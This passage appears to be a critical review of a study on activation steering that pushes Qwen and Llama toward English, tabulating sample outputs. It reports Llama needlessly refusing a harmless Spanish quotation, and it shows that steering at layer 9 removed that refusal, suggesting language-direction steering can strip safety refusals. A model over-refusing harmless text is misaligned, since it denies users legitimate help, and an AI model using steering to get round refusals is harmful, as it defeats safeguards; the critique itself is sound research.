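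Srivastav generated more than 1.26 million outputs but supports his claim that steering preserves meaning with a few samples, some of which count against it. The table describes responses to three prompts with steering towards English.

| Model and prompt | Layer and strength | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese news item about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize | Layer 12, strength 3 | Begins in Chinese and continues in English after Dylan's name |
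| Same prompt | Layer 18, strength 2 | Fluent English that denies Dylan won the 2016 prize |
| Qwen, Spanish remark about diabetes | Layer 14, strength 3 | Begins "La statement you provided", then continues in English |
| Llama, Spanish quotation about mice that no longer have diabetes | Layer 5, strength 5 | A refusal in English |
| Same prompt | Layer 9, strength 1 | Spanish mixed with English words, with no refusal |
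| Same prompt | Layer 9, strength 2 | Fluent English, with no refusal |

Without steering, Qwen confirmed that Dylan had won the prize, although it disputed another part of the news item. The steered answer, which denied that he had won, therefore differed in content as well as language. But a model with 2 billion parameters makes many factual mistakes anyway, so one example can't establish that steering caused this one.

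Without steering, Llama refused the last prompt in Spanish, apparently mistaking a harmless quotation for a dangerous request. With steering at layer 5, it refused in English, which Srivastav cites as evidence that steering changes only the linguistic form and leaves safety behaviour intact. But steering at layer 9 removed the refusal at both strengths. Although this corrected a mistake, it shows that steering along a language direction can also change whether the model refuses. Finding out how often this happens, and whether it extends to harmful requests, would require testing many harmless and harmful prompts, with equally strong steering in random directions as a control.
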